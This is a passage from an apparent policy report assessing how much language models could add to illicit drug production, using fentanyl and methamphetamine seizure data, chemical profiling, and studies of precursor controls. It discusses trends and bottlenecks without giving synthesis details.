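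### Fentanyl and simpler methods

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much more potent than heroin, provides a stronger case that information changed a drug market. US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from roughly 3,000 in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2018. In *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Pardo, Taylor and colleagues (2019) asked why this had not happened sooner. Fentanyl was also cheaper than heroin, and some experts had long predicted that it would take over.

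Illicit synthetic opioids had reached American users several times since the late 1970s, but the earlier outbreaks were mostly local and only one lasted more than two years. Pardo and colleagues explain that production depended on a few capable chemists, so police could end an outbreak by finding its source. By the time of their study, the newest outbreak had lasted nearly six years. They argue that producers had been helped by new, easier and more efficient methods spreading online, and that suppliers in China and Mexico were beyond the reach of American police.

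If they are right, a lack of practical skill once limited production, and better information eased that limit by reducing the skill required. This has the same effect as shortening a process in Kremer's formula, which helps weaker producers proportionally more. It is also the most direct historical precedent for the worry about language models. However, the argument combines two events, the invention of simpler methods and their spread online. A model that only repeats published methods contributes to the spread, which the web had already made easy. To repeat the effect of the invention, it would have to devise a simpler method or adapt a published one for people who could not otherwise use it.

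Pardo and colleagues present easier methods of making fentanyl as one of several causes of the North American outbreak. China's chemical and pharmaceutical industries had also outgrown the government's capacity to regulate them. Fentanyl is so potent that a small parcel holds many doses, and online markets, digital currency and international post let low-level dealers buy directly from producers abroad. The researchers doubt that dealers turned to fentanyl because heroin was scarce, as appears to have happened in Estonia about twenty years earlier, because fentanyl appeared at the same time in Canada and in parts of Europe that had no shortage. They also reject rising demand as the cause, since few users were looking for fentanyl at first.

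Profit is an obvious rival explanation. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) estimates that fentanyl is perhaps 99% cheaper per dose than heroin at the point of import. But dealers had a reason to prefer fentanyl long before 2013, so the saving doesn't explain the timing unless fentanyl's cost had recently fallen. Easier methods or weak regulation could have lowered it.

Geography is evidence against information being the largest factor in fentanyl's spread. Chemists anywhere could read methods posted online, yet almost all of the fentanyl in the United States came from abroad, mainly from China and Mexico. Through 2017 it was also far more common in the eastern states than in the west. Loose regulation, an existing chemical industry and established smuggling routes explain that pattern better than access to online methods does. Simpler methods may have increased the number of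 people able to make fentanyl, but these other factors determined who made it on a large scale.

### What written sources lack

Written instructions are often unreliable. The National Drug Intelligence Center described online information as sufficient for a novice, but also reported that misinformation was fairly common and could lead to serious injury or death. Both can be true, because a novice may have access to all the correct information and still be unable to distinguish it from the errors mixed in with it.

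More sources can make that problem worse. Suppose a novice has two underground accounts of a process, one of them correct. Choosing blindly gives a 50% chance of picking the right one. If the web adds eight more accounts and only two are correct, the chance falls to 30%, even though the number of correct accounts has risen from one to three. An experienced chemist can recognise the correct accounts, and so benefits from having more to choose from. The novice lacks that judgment, and a language model that reliably supplied it could add a lot without revealing anything new.

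Readers also cannot ask a written source questions. If an author has skipped a step that seemed obvious, or assumed equipment the reader does not own, the reader has to search again or guess. Forums partly solved this long before language models, and of the older sources they are the closest to a conversation with a model. But a forum reply may take days, and it may be wrong. A model answers at once, in words suited to the person asking, and will explain the same point repeatedly. Its advantage over a forum is smaller than its advantage over a book, and smaller still for someone who can ask an experienced cook.

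The last gap is in diagnosing failures. Written instructions describe what should happen and, at best, list a few common failures. They cannot account for what a particular person did, so a cook whose batch fails may repeat the mistake. If the instructions are wrong, following them more carefully will not help, but a model might detect the error by comparing them with general chemical knowledge.

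A model might also repeat the error, because its training text can include the same mistakes, and a novice may not be able to tell from the fluent wording that the advice is wrong. Diagnosis also depends on what the person reports. A cook without instruments or training may not notice the detail that matters, and even chemists leave some conditions unrecorded. Model tests can measure whether the advice is correct when the problem is described well, but finding out whether a novice can describe it that well and act on the answer requires a trial with people.

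### The disappearing web-only baseline

The internet was free of language models when instructions first spread on the web, but it no longer is. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still get an AI-written summary from a search engine. Such a summary can combine several sources and resolve their disagreements, so a trial that compares a model with "the internet only" may give both groups some of the help it is meant to measure.

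Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task using the web without AI and 15% succeed with a model, an uplift of ten percentage points. If AI-written answers in search results give 40% of the control group the same help as the model, 9% of that group will succeed and the measured uplift will be only six points, even though the model is as useful as before. This error may be smaller for illicit chemistry than for ordinary subjects if search engines decline to write answers about making drugs. In that case, the control group in a trial that uses a harmless substitute task would get more AI help from search than people attempting the real task would.

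Researchers can block AI answers, restrict participants to older pages or give them a fixed collection of documents. Each of these moves the baseline back to an earlier date. To estimate what a new model adds for someone whose search engine already includes one, researchers should let the control group search as people now do and record how much AI-written help it receives.

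## What seized laboratories and seized drugs show

Laboratories and drugs seized by police show what producers did, not just what they could have read in published instructions. They also show how producers changed their methods when a government cut off access to something they needed. Seizures rarely reveal where producers learned the work, but they give some idea of which inputs were hard to replace.

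### Equipment, scale and method

*Trends of clandestine laboratories manufacturing methamphetamine in New Zealand between 2009–2021* (Bogun, McKinnel and colleagues, 2022) compiles records of suspected laboratories and of border seizures of methamphetamine and its main precursors. The most common method stayed the same throughout, while producers changed the chemicals and the details of the process. Bogun and colleagues attribute these changes largely to enforcement, new laws and the response to the COVID-19 pandemic. If they are right, producers replaced whatever had become hard to get and otherwise kept to a method they knew. This explanation may understate the role of information, because there is no record of when cooks learned something new, as there is of when laws changed.

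Equipment seems to be only a minor obstacle for small producers. Tao and Tao (2026), in *Illicit Drug Production in China*, studied court judgments in 96 production cases from 2010 to 2020 and found mainly household equipment. Only seven groups had a reactor, a purpose-built vessel suited to larger batches. New Zealand restricted sales of laboratory glassware, and Tao and Tao think this probably explains why the use of glass apparatus in its illegal laboratories fell from 53% in 2009 to 31% in 2018. But the use of reactors there rose from 16% in 2009 to 35% in 2021, so producers appear to have switched equipment.

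Poor equipment has a larger effect on quality. None of the methamphetamine in the Chinese cases was more than 90% pure, while the American average reached 96.4% in 2020. Tao and Tao suggest that the Chinese groups used crude equipment, controlled conditions poorly and lacked professional help, while American supply came mostly from large plants using a different route. They also say that reactors were scarce partly because of their cost and partly because running one takes training, and most of the producers had little formal education. The effects of equipment and skill are hard to separate, because a group that can't run a reactor has no reason to buy one.

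Small groups can still make large quantities. Nearly two-thirds of the Chinese groups had one to four members, and 58 of the 96 worked in private homes. Yet one case involved 275 kg of methamphetamine made in five days, and another involved 397 kg of ketamine made in two. Of the Australian laboratories whose size was known, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Illicit Drug Data Report 2019–20* classifies 44% as "addict-based", 28% as other small-scale, 24% as medium and 4% as industrial. About three-quarters of all detected sites were in residential areas.

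The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission says that a producer's choice of method depends on influences such as the person's skill and the availability of precursors. It gives these as examples, not a full list, and doesn't mention access to instructions. Its comparison of two drugs is consistent with both influences mattering. The usual ways of making methamphetamine are comparatively simple and use readily available precursors, while MDMA takes more knowledge of chemistry and its precursors are harder to obtain. In 2019–20 police found 162 laboratories making methamphetamine or related stimulants and 11 making MDMA. These figures can't show whether skill or materials matters more, because MDMA is more demanding in both respects and demand for the two drugs also differs.

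### The same instructions, different places

As with fentanyl, geography suggests that lack of information is not the main obstacle. The number of laboratories detected in Australia fell by 391, from 703 in 2010–11 to 312 in 2019–20. Queensland and Western Australia accounted for 374 of that net decline, while Victoria's total rose from 63 to 77. *Application of a Microfluidic Gas-to-Liquid Interface for Extraction of Target Amphetamines*, a paper on detecting drug laboratories from air samples, reports that producers in New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia each favoured a different method in 2015–16. Local supplies could explain these differences, and so could cooks learning from others nearby.

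Chinese cases also cluster geographically. Sichuan had 34 of the 96 cases and Guangdong 31, while no other province had more than nine. Tao and Tao point to established networks in both provinces for making, moving and distributing precursors, and suggest that a long local history with drugs also contributes.

European countries specialise in different kinds of drug production. The table gives laboratory counts for 2024 from *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), part of the annual European Drug Report by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA).

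| Drug | Laboratories dismantled in the EU, 2024 | Country with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 252 | Czechia, 184 |
| Amphetamine | 110 | Netherlands, 33 |
| Synthetic cathinones (a family of stimulants) | 63 | Poland, 47 |
| MDMA | 59 | Netherlands, 47 |
| Ketamine | 1 | not applicable |

Supply chains, experienced people and nearby buyers are the obvious explanations for the pattern. Some of it may also come from policing, because a force that knows one kind of laboratory well will probably find more of them. The counts also give equal weight to sites of very different sizes. EUDA reports that small sites probably serve local markets, while the larger ones, found mostly in Belgium and the Netherlands, also supply buyers outside the EU. EUDA considers it difficult to say with authority whether European production is escalating, because nobody knows how much most sites could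 produce.

### Fewer laboratories and more methamphetamine

*Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the World Drug Report 2026 from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures worldwide tripled between 2014 and 2024. Over the same period, the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94% and the quantity of intercepted precursors by 85%. The amount of methamphetamine seized per dismantled laboratory therefore rose about fiftyfold.

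UNODC offers three reasons. Production has shifted to larger sites, producers have moved to countries with weaker controls, and governments now use a narrower definition of a laboratory, which leaves out related sites for storage, tablet pressing, packaging and dumping waste.

The definition of a laboratory could greatly change a country's total. In Australia in 2019–20, only 13% of detected laboratories were active, with chemicals and equipment in use. Another 34% were stores of items already used, 42% were stores of items not yet used, and 11% were old sites. If Australia had counted only the active ones, its total would have dropped 87%, from 312 to about 41, with no change in production. The EU's 237 dumping sites in 2024 would likewise be counted or left out depending on the definition. The 94% is therefore not a measure of how many producers have gone out of business.

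However, part of the change is real. American police seized more than 6,000 methamphetamine laboratories in 1999. DEA (2024), announcing that year's threat assessment, reported that 60 were recorded in the United States in 2023 and that nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the country came from Mexico. Instructions were at least as easy to find in 2023, so a lack of them does not explain why small American producers disappeared. Organised groups abroad, with more equipment and better access to precursors, took over the supply.

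### How profiling identifies a route

Chemical profiling is the laboratory analysis of seized drugs to infer how they were made. A reaction rarely turns all of its starting material into the intended product. Some remains unreacted and some turns into by-products, and purification seldom removes every trace of either. Because these traces differ by route, a forensic chemist separates a sample into its components, identifies the minor ones, and compares the pattern with those that known routes leave. *75 years of forensic profiling* dates the use of impurities to profile amphetamine-type drugs to the 1970s, when chemists wanted to establish the route and to see whether separate seizures resembled each other.

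Sometimes the traces also indicate which chemical a producer used to make the precursor. This is useful evidence about supply, because a producer who buys a finished precursor needs less chemistry than one who has to make it.

Very pure drugs leave little to analyse, so the method may work worst on those made by the most skilled producers. In practice, though, it fails on few samples. American chemists who profiled 458 fentanyl powders in 2023 could not determine the route for six, and another 19 showed signs of more than one route.

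Chemical profiling shows how a drug was made, but not who made it. When the dominant production route changes, established producers may have learned a new method, or producers who already used it may have replaced them. Only the first explanation involves producers acquiring new information, and profiling can't distinguish between the two.

### Two changes of route in American data

Methamphetamine has two main routes, one that starts from ingredients of cold medicines and one that doesn't need them. Mexico, the main source of American supply, began restricting imports of the medicine ingredients in 2005. In 2007 it announced that it would ban imports in 2008 and any use by 2009. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that Mexican production fell in 2007 and early 2008, and that by late 2008 traffickers had adapted, partly by finding other supplies of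 the ingredients and partly by switching to the second route.

Profiling shows that the medicine-free route became dominant. An Associated Press story in the Press Herald, citing the DEA, put its share at 85% of samples in the third quarter of 2011, up from 50% a little more than a year earlier. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) again lists it as the primary route, and DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report* gives its share as 97.9% of the 486 samples profiled that year. The product was also about 95% pure. It consisted almost entirely of the more potent of the molecule's two mirror-image forms, which indicates that producers were removing the other one. These producers can therefore carry out difficult chemistry reliably on a large scale.

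Fentanyl production changed more recently. In DEA's *Annual Fentanyl Report CY 2023* (2025), most samples from 2019 were made by a long-established route. A newer published route overtook it in 2020, and by 2023 that route or a modified version of it accounted for about 94% of both powders and tablets. The table shows how quickly the modified version spread.

| Drug | Period | Finding in profiled US samples |
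|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | about mid-2010 | 50% from the medicine-free route |
| Methamphetamine | third quarter of 2011 | 85% from the medicine-free route |
| Methamphetamine | 2024 | 97.9% from the medicine-free route |
| Fentanyl | 2019 | older route most common |
| Fentanyl | 2020 | newer route most common, none clearly modified |
| Fentanyl powder | 2021 | about 10% of newer-route samples clearly modified |
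| Fentanyl powder | 2022 | about 71% of newer-route samples clearly modified |
| Fentanyl powder | 2023 | 74% of newer-route samples clearly modified |

Neither series is a random sample of the drugs Americans use. For methamphetamine, the DEA selects seizures by region, size and purity, and warns that the samples are not representative of all federal seizures. In the same report, it estimates with 95% confidence that 98 to 100% of the methamphetamine in its regional laboratories came from the medicine-free route. That interval accounts for chance but not for how the DEA chose the samples. Still, nearly every sample came from that route, so the selection would have to be extremely skewed to reverse the conclusion.

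The choice of samples affects purity figures much more. The average purity of profiled fentanyl powder rose from 19.2% in 2022 to 33.5% in 2023. The DEA thinks the likely cause was its own decision, partway through 2022, to concentrate on wholesale seizures, which dealers have not yet diluted as much, so the rise may not reflect more skilled producers. All the powder in the DEA's regional laboratories averaged 19.7% in 2023.

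### What the delays reveal about information

When a new control restricted one route to methamphetamine, another already existed, so producers did not have to wait for somebody to work one out. The Press Herald traces the medicine-free route to the western United States in the 1960s and 1970s, and reports that it almost disappeared from American production after the government controlled its key precursor in 1980. Mexican producers returned to this method, which was at least thirty years old, and employed professional chemists who could develop it for a factory.

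It still took about three years from the announcement of the Mexican ban, or about five from the first restrictions, for the medicine-free route to account for half of American samples. Finding and understanding the method could have taken no longer than that, and probably took much less, because producers also had to arrange new supplies, equip plants, train workers and use up old stock, and the drug then had to cross the border and reach a DEA laboratory. The first signs of adaptation appeared far sooner, by late 2008.

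How much a language model could have sped this up depends on whether a group does the work in sequence or all at once. Suppose a group needs nine months to secure a new supply of precursors and three months to learn the new route. If it does one after the other, perfect instructions could cut the delay from twelve months to nine. If it does both at once, better instructions save no time, because securing the precursors still takes nine months. A group with several people and a paid chemist can do both at once. Someone working alone may not be able to, which is one reason information could save a small producer more time.

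Small American producers did not switch to the medicine-free route as Mexican producers had. When sales restrictions made the medicine ingredients harder to buy in bulk, many users turned to a simpler method that still needed those ingredients but made only enough for themselves. They could have read about the medicine-free route as easily as anyone in Mexico, which suggests that they lacked the materials or skill to switch. But the simpler method did spread from one amateur to another, so information helped them cope with the shortage while they still depended on the medicine.

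The first change in fentanyl production took about as long. Governments placed two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017. UNODC's *An expanding synthetic drugs market* (2020) reports that producers switched to other methods that used uncontrolled chemicals, and by 2020 a different route was the most common in American samples. The later modification spread faster, going from no clear cases to about 71% of newer-route powder in two years. Another variation, the use of a disguised precursor, rose from about 2% in 2022 to 36% in 2023.

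The speed of this change shows that at least some large producers could adjust a process within a year or two, whether they devised the change themselves, copied it or hired someone who understood it. We cannot infer from it how many people know the route, because if three organisations made most of the supply, a decision by one of them could change a third of the samples without anyone else learning anything.

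The seizure record also gives a baseline, because general-purpose chatbots reached the public only at the end of November 2022, after the change in methamphetamine routes and most of the changes in fentanyl routes. Producers were already changing routes this quickly without language models, so a new route in the seizures of 2026 would not by itself show that one had helped. Stronger evidence would be producers switching routes much sooner after comparable controls, or producers without a chemist using capable new methods.

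### Designer precursors

Designer precursors, which are chemicals made to replace controlled ones, are the most direct evidence of chemical ingenuity in the drug trade. UNODC distinguishes them from ordinary industrial chemicals that happen to be useful and uncontrolled. Most designer precursors have little or no legitimate use. Some are disguised versions of a controlled precursor, and producers can turn them back into the original. Others are substances that normally exist only partway through a process.

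Controls have lagged behind. The international list began with twelve substances in 1988 and gained ten in 1992, one from 1993 to 2013, and six from 2014 to 2019. UNODC notes that the number of possible disguises is in theory almost unlimited, so a list of named chemicals will always be behind.

In Europe, seizures of chemicals for synthetic drugs peaked at 178 tonnes in 2023 and fell to 64 tonnes in 2024, which was still above the ten-year average of about 54 tonnes. EUDA attributes the drop to new international controls on a range of alternative chemicals. Preliminary figures for 2025 already show new alternatives, with Spain reporting seizures of two tonnes. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of dismantled laboratories rose from 93 to 110 for amphetamine and from 36 to 59 for MDMA, and barely changed for methamphetamine. Producers may have been using stockpiles, or chemicals that customs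 officers did not yet recognise.

Producers also go back to old precursors. UNODC reports that after 2022, as some of the newer chemicals came under control, traffickers in some countries seem to have returned mainly to the medicine ingredients, which made up about two-thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. Going back requires a supplier but no new chemistry. A producer who already knows two routes can use whichever precursor is cheaper or safer to obtain, and gains little from extra information until both become scarce.

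Once a chemist has designed a substitute and someone has arranged to manufacture it, every other producer needs only the chemical and a short set of instructions. As with the simpler fentanyl methods, a language model would add more by helping to invent the next substitute than by repeating instructions, but people who want a new substitute can probably already hire a chemist.

The European Commission has proposed controlling whole chemical families of designer precursors at once. If the law passes and works, slight variations on a banned substance will no longer be legal, and producers will have to look for something less chemically similar. Chemical knowledge would then become more valuable, because producers had plenty of information about the easy route but could lack it for a harder one.

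### The Dutch yield tests

The Netherlands Forensic Institute makes illegal drugs about twice a year to find out how much a process yields. The institute's *Police and NFI investigate proceeds from crystal meth* (2023) explains that police who close a laboratory often find only empty containers with some residue. To confiscate the profits, they need to estimate how much of the drug the missing chemicals would have made. When a new precursor turns up, the institute's chemists identify its structure, reconstruct the producers' method, build a miniature copy of their setup and run the process.

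Some precursors convert very well, while others give many by-products and much less of the drug. The chemists doing this work are professionals with good instruments who know both the starting material and the method, yet they still run the experiment before stating a yield. Written knowledge evidently leaves a good deal of uncertainty about performance.

This evidence has limits. A court needs a yield figure that will survive challenge, which is a higher standard than a producer needs. The tests also concern new processes, which may have no published yield. And uncertainty about how much a process will yield is different from uncertainty about whether it will work, so the tests bear more on uplift in scale than on the chance of success. For example, if better advice raised a group's yield from 50% to 60% (invented figures), the group would make a fifth more of the drug from the same stock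 of precursors. A written answer can suggest such an improvement, but only running the process can confirm it.

One of the institute's experts also says that, in most cases, the people who do the work "know nothing about chemistry" and follow the recipe they have been given, which is often the simplest available. A Mexican producer sentenced to 15 years in prison had been involved in several of the Dutch laboratories, so a person brought at least some of the know-how. A worker with no knowledge of chemistry can evidently run a process when an organisation supplies the recipe, the chemicals and the premises, so not every cook needs to be skilled. This is much weaker evidence about whether the same worker could succeed alone with the same recipe, because somebody else had already chosen a process that worked and perhaps corrected the early mistakes.

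According to the institute, each precursor ban closes off the shortest and easiest route and pushes producers towards longer ones, in which they may have to make the precursor themselves. Extra steps hurt weaker producers proportionally more, as in Kremer's formula, so longer routes should drive out the less skilled first. Longer routes may also create more points at which good troubleshooting advice could help.

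### Who gets caught

Police are more likely to find careless producers, who attract neighbours' complaints, have accidents or leave waste where someone will notice it. If 100 careful producers each have a 5% chance of discovery and 100 careless ones each have a 20% chance, police will find about 5 careful producers and 20 careless ones. Careless producers will then account for four-fifths of the seized laboratories, although they run only half of all laboratories. Surveys of seized laboratories therefore probably exaggerate how crude the typical operation is, and the household equipment in the Chinese cases may partly reflect which producers reached court.

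No one knows how many laboratories police miss. Tao and Tao cite a 2008 estimate that nearly 90% of Australian laboratories went undetected, and think something similar may be true of China. Their 96 cases cover eleven years, whereas Chinese authorities shut down 123 laboratories in 2021 alone, so the cases are only a small part even of the laboratories police found.

Discovery also depends on what police happen to learn. Dutch police found 32 methamphetamine laboratories in 2020 and 15 in each of the next two years. The Netherlands Forensic Institute attributes the peak to messages from Encrochat, an encrypted phone service, which gave police a great deal of information. Someone who saw only these counts might have concluded that production had doubled and then halved. A single large seizure can distort totals by weight just as badly. In 2019, Australia seized 1,300 kg of one type of precursor,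 99% of it in one seizure.

The lack of data on failed attempts is the most serious gap for anyone estimating uplift. Only one of the 96 Chinese cases records an attempt that produced the wrong substance. The implied success rate of about 99% is not credible, because people who fail and give up leave little evidence for police to find and even less basis for prosecution.

Success rates estimated from police records can be badly wrong if successful drug makers are more likely to be caught. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a drug and 100 succeed. Those who succeed keep working and have a 10% chance of being discovered, while those who fail soon stop and have a 1% chance. Police then find 10 successes and 9 failures, so more than half of the recorded attempts succeeded, compared with one in ten of all attempts. The Australian sites with unused chemicals and equipment are also hard to count,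 because no one can tell whether the people there would have managed to make anything.

Seized drugs give a differently biased sample from seized laboratories. Laboratory surveys include many small producers but miss plants in other countries, while drug profiling programmes mostly examine what large producers sell. The 486 methamphetamine samples from 2024 represented about 13 tonnes of the drug, an average of 27 kg each. A novice who made a few grams for personal use would almost never appear in this data, nor would one who tried and failed, with or without a language model's help.

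## What happened when precursor chemicals became scarce

When a new law or police operation suddenly removes a source of precursors, it creates a natural experiment on what limits producers. If the limit is a shortage of precursors, output should fall, even though producers know as much as before. If the limit is a lack of information, producers have precursors to spare, and losing some should change little.

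The effect of a precursor shortage depends on its size. Suppose a group has enough precursors for ten batches a month but enough skilled labour for only six. Losing 30% of its precursors leaves output at six batches, while losing 60% reduces it to four. A severe enough shortage of any necessary input will stop production, so a fall in output after a drastic cut shows only that precursors now limit production. A large fall after a small cut is better evidence that they already limited it before the cut.

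How long output stays low after a shortage is separate evidence. Producers can recover by finding another supplier, moving, or learning a different synthesis route, and better chemical information helps mainly with learning a new route.

### The 1995 disruption

In the mid-1990s the DEA was trying to shut down chemical companies that knowingly sold large quantities of precursors to traffickers, according to *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996). The authorities closed one such company in 1995, and new federal rules on methamphetamine precursors took effect that August.

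In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked the price and purity of methamphetamine, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest, before and after the disruption.

| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | near its old level within 18 months |
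| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell 50% | near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | fell 35% | near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50% | near their old level within 18 months |

The share of arrestees using methamphetamine also fell by 55%, although property and violent crime did not fall substantially. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), notes that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change in the California data. A general crackdown on drugs, or a change in how hospitals kept records, would probably have affected those admissions too.

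In the autumn of 1995, a gram of what dealers sold contained less than a quarter as much methamphetamine as it had in the spring, although producers still knew the same methods. For people who already had a working method, materials were the bottleneck. Better instructions could have helped them only by showing them how to get more from the remaining precursors or do without them.

The recovery is harder to interpret, because totals for a whole market don't show who recovered or how. The closed company's customers may have found new suppliers, or they may have been replaced by producers with other suppliers. The price returned to normal more than a year before purity did, so for a time buyers may have paid the old price for a weaker drug.

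### Limits on cold medicines

When the study of the 1995 disruption appeared, Pollack pointed out in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that evidence about efforts to cut drug supply is rare, and that policymakers ask for it even more rarely. The 1995 disruption was unusually large. A more typical measure came between 2004 and 2006, when 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and many required a logbook of buyers.

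The states acted at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, to compare those that had a law in a given month with those that did not. Their basic model is

Y(s,t) = β × Law(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + error

where *Y* is an outcome such as the number of laboratories police found in state *s* in month *t*, and *Law* is 0 before the restriction and 1 after it. The term α removes lasting differences between states, γ removes changes that affected the whole country, and β is the effect of the law. Removing the national trend was essential, because laboratory numbers had started falling before the states acted, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the laws with that decline too.

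The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. The number fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories and 54% for the next size up, while the 22% fall for the largest could have been due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues weighted laboratories by how much they could make and estimate that production capacity within a state fell by 26%. The true declines may have been larger, since some police forces used the logbooks to find repeat buyers and so probably discovered a greater share of the remaining laboratories.

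The laws seem to have had no noticeable effect on users. The average price was $49 a gram before the laws, and the estimated change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the version of the statistical model. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Workplace drug tests, hospital records and drug arrests showed no effect.

The likely explanation is that small American laboratories supplied too little of the market. The DEA estimated that they made about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and that seizures at the south-western border, mostly of Mexican product, represented 53%. If the small laboratories lost 26% of their capacity, total supply would fall by about 9%, which Mexican groups could probably replace. The DEA reported that imports from Mexico were rising at the time.

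Another study, by Freylejer and Orr, found that prices did rise. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary of it, the restrictions raised American production costs by 114–190%, and prices rose by 30–35% near the Mexican border and 40–55% in the states farthest from it. Without the extra imports, the price increases would have been several times larger. The two studies agree that the replacement supply came from imports but disagree about how completely it filled the gap.

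Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for the medicines. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a synthetic counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the law. They found that laboratory seizures fell by 77%, but found no effect on price.

Small producers were again limited by materials, and many closed when they lost access to the medicines they used. Other suppliers replaced nearly all of the lost production. The reverse probably holds too. If losing a third of the laboratories did not reduce consumption, a language model that enabled a similar number to open might not increase it much, as long as cheap imports were available. The new laboratories would still cause fires and leave toxic waste.

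### Cunningham's time series and their critics

The largest body of work on precursor controls is a set of twelve studies by James Cunningham and his co-authors, covering 26 regulations. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviewed all twelve. The Mississippi study is by a different Cunningham, with a different team and method.

Each study uses ARIMA-intervention analysis, which predicts each month's figure from the series' trend, seasonal pattern and recent values. It then tests whether the average level shifted when a regulation began. Most studies also check that the same shift did not appear for other drugs or in neighbouring states.

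Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35% after a federal law on wholesale sales took effect in 1989, by 48% after the 1995 rules and by 53% after another set in 1997. Four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect. In Mexico, treatment admissions fell by 56% after the closure of a single company in 2007, but by only 15% after the national ban of 2008. Cunningham's team also reported that controls on the chemicals used to process heroin and cocaine had large effects on those drugs.

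*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) compared the first of these studies, on hospital admissions, with other evidence about the same three events.

| Indicator | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department mentions of methamphetamine | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency department mentions of other drugs | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Methamphetamine price | rose for nine months | did not rise | rose about 10% for one quarter |
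| Arrestees testing positive | no data | fell | fell in one of five cities |
| Treatment admissions | no data | fell | did not fall |

The 1989 law took effect just as the United States and Colombia began an aggressive campaign against cocaine. Emergency-room mentions of several drugs fell together, so the precursor law may explain only part of the fall in methamphetamine cases. The evidence for 1997 is mixed. For 1995, most indicators agree, but the price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price tripled. A quarterly average can hide a short spike, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the series gives the price per pure gram. A fall in purity from 90% to 20% would raise that price four and a half times even if dealers charged the same for each bag.

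Giommoni's objections mostly concern the later studies. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, yet Cunningham's team found that prices and purity in the United States changed as soon as a regulation began. They attribute this to producers keeping no stocks of the chemicals, but cocaine already in transit should still have delayed the effect. Colombia also changed its strategy in 2006, the year of the most successful cocaine regulation, and its cocaine seizures rose by 60% over the next three years.

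Other results are hard to reconcile with one another. American methamphetamine became purer after two Canadian regulations in 2003 and less pure after a third in 2004, although the first two covered the more important chemicals. The team also dated the start of Mexico's restrictions to November 2005 in two studies but to January 2005 in another, where the earlier date coincided with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation and recommended that future studies register their methods in advance.

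He still finds the results for American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia independently reached similar conclusions. The 1995 disruption is therefore the best evidence that a precursor shortage can sharply reduce supply. The claims about cocaine and heroin need to be confirmed with data from other countries, which buy cocaine from the same producers and should have had the same shortages.

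### What separated success from failure

Giommoni and colleagues' systematic review covers 26 studies of 37 interventions. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

| Target of the intervention | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale sales | 5 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 7 | 18 |
| Companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 0 |

These totals are less informative than they look. The 26 studies include all twelve of Cunningham's, so one team produced nearly half the evidence. The review also counts the 1995 company closure and the 1995 federal rules as two successes, although they came within months of each other and the studies report almost the same fall in purity, 70 and 68 percentage points. The two results may well reflect a single event. The reviewers also saw a high risk in seven of the studies that something else had influenced the results.

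The review also uses "effective" for very different results, so an intervention can count as effective against one kind of producer even if it makes no difference to users. The review rates seven retail restrictions as effective but concludes that such restrictions had little impact, because in North America they closed small laboratories without affecting the drug's price or purity.

The failures had three main causes. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. Others affected only small producers, as the cold-medicine laws did. In the remaining cases, producers or dealers found supplies elsewhere. Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the successful interventions all removed a critical ingredient. This is partly circular, because the best evidence that an ingredient was critical is that removing it reduced supply. The more useful finding is that a control works better when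 it reaches the main producers' source and they cannot easily replace it.

The Czech Republic restricted medicines used to make methamphetamine, but neighbouring countries still sold them, and many Czech producers were small. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study by Petruželka and Barták, found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but growing involvement by organised crime and foreign nationals. Controls can shift production towards groups better at obtaining precursors.

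None of the 26 studies concerns fentanyl, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. The review therefore cannot show whether controls still work now that these precursors are common.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

The most important recent case is the decline in American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, though it may not have involved a precursor shortage. These deaths rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, possibly tied to action by the Chinese government, led to much of the decline.

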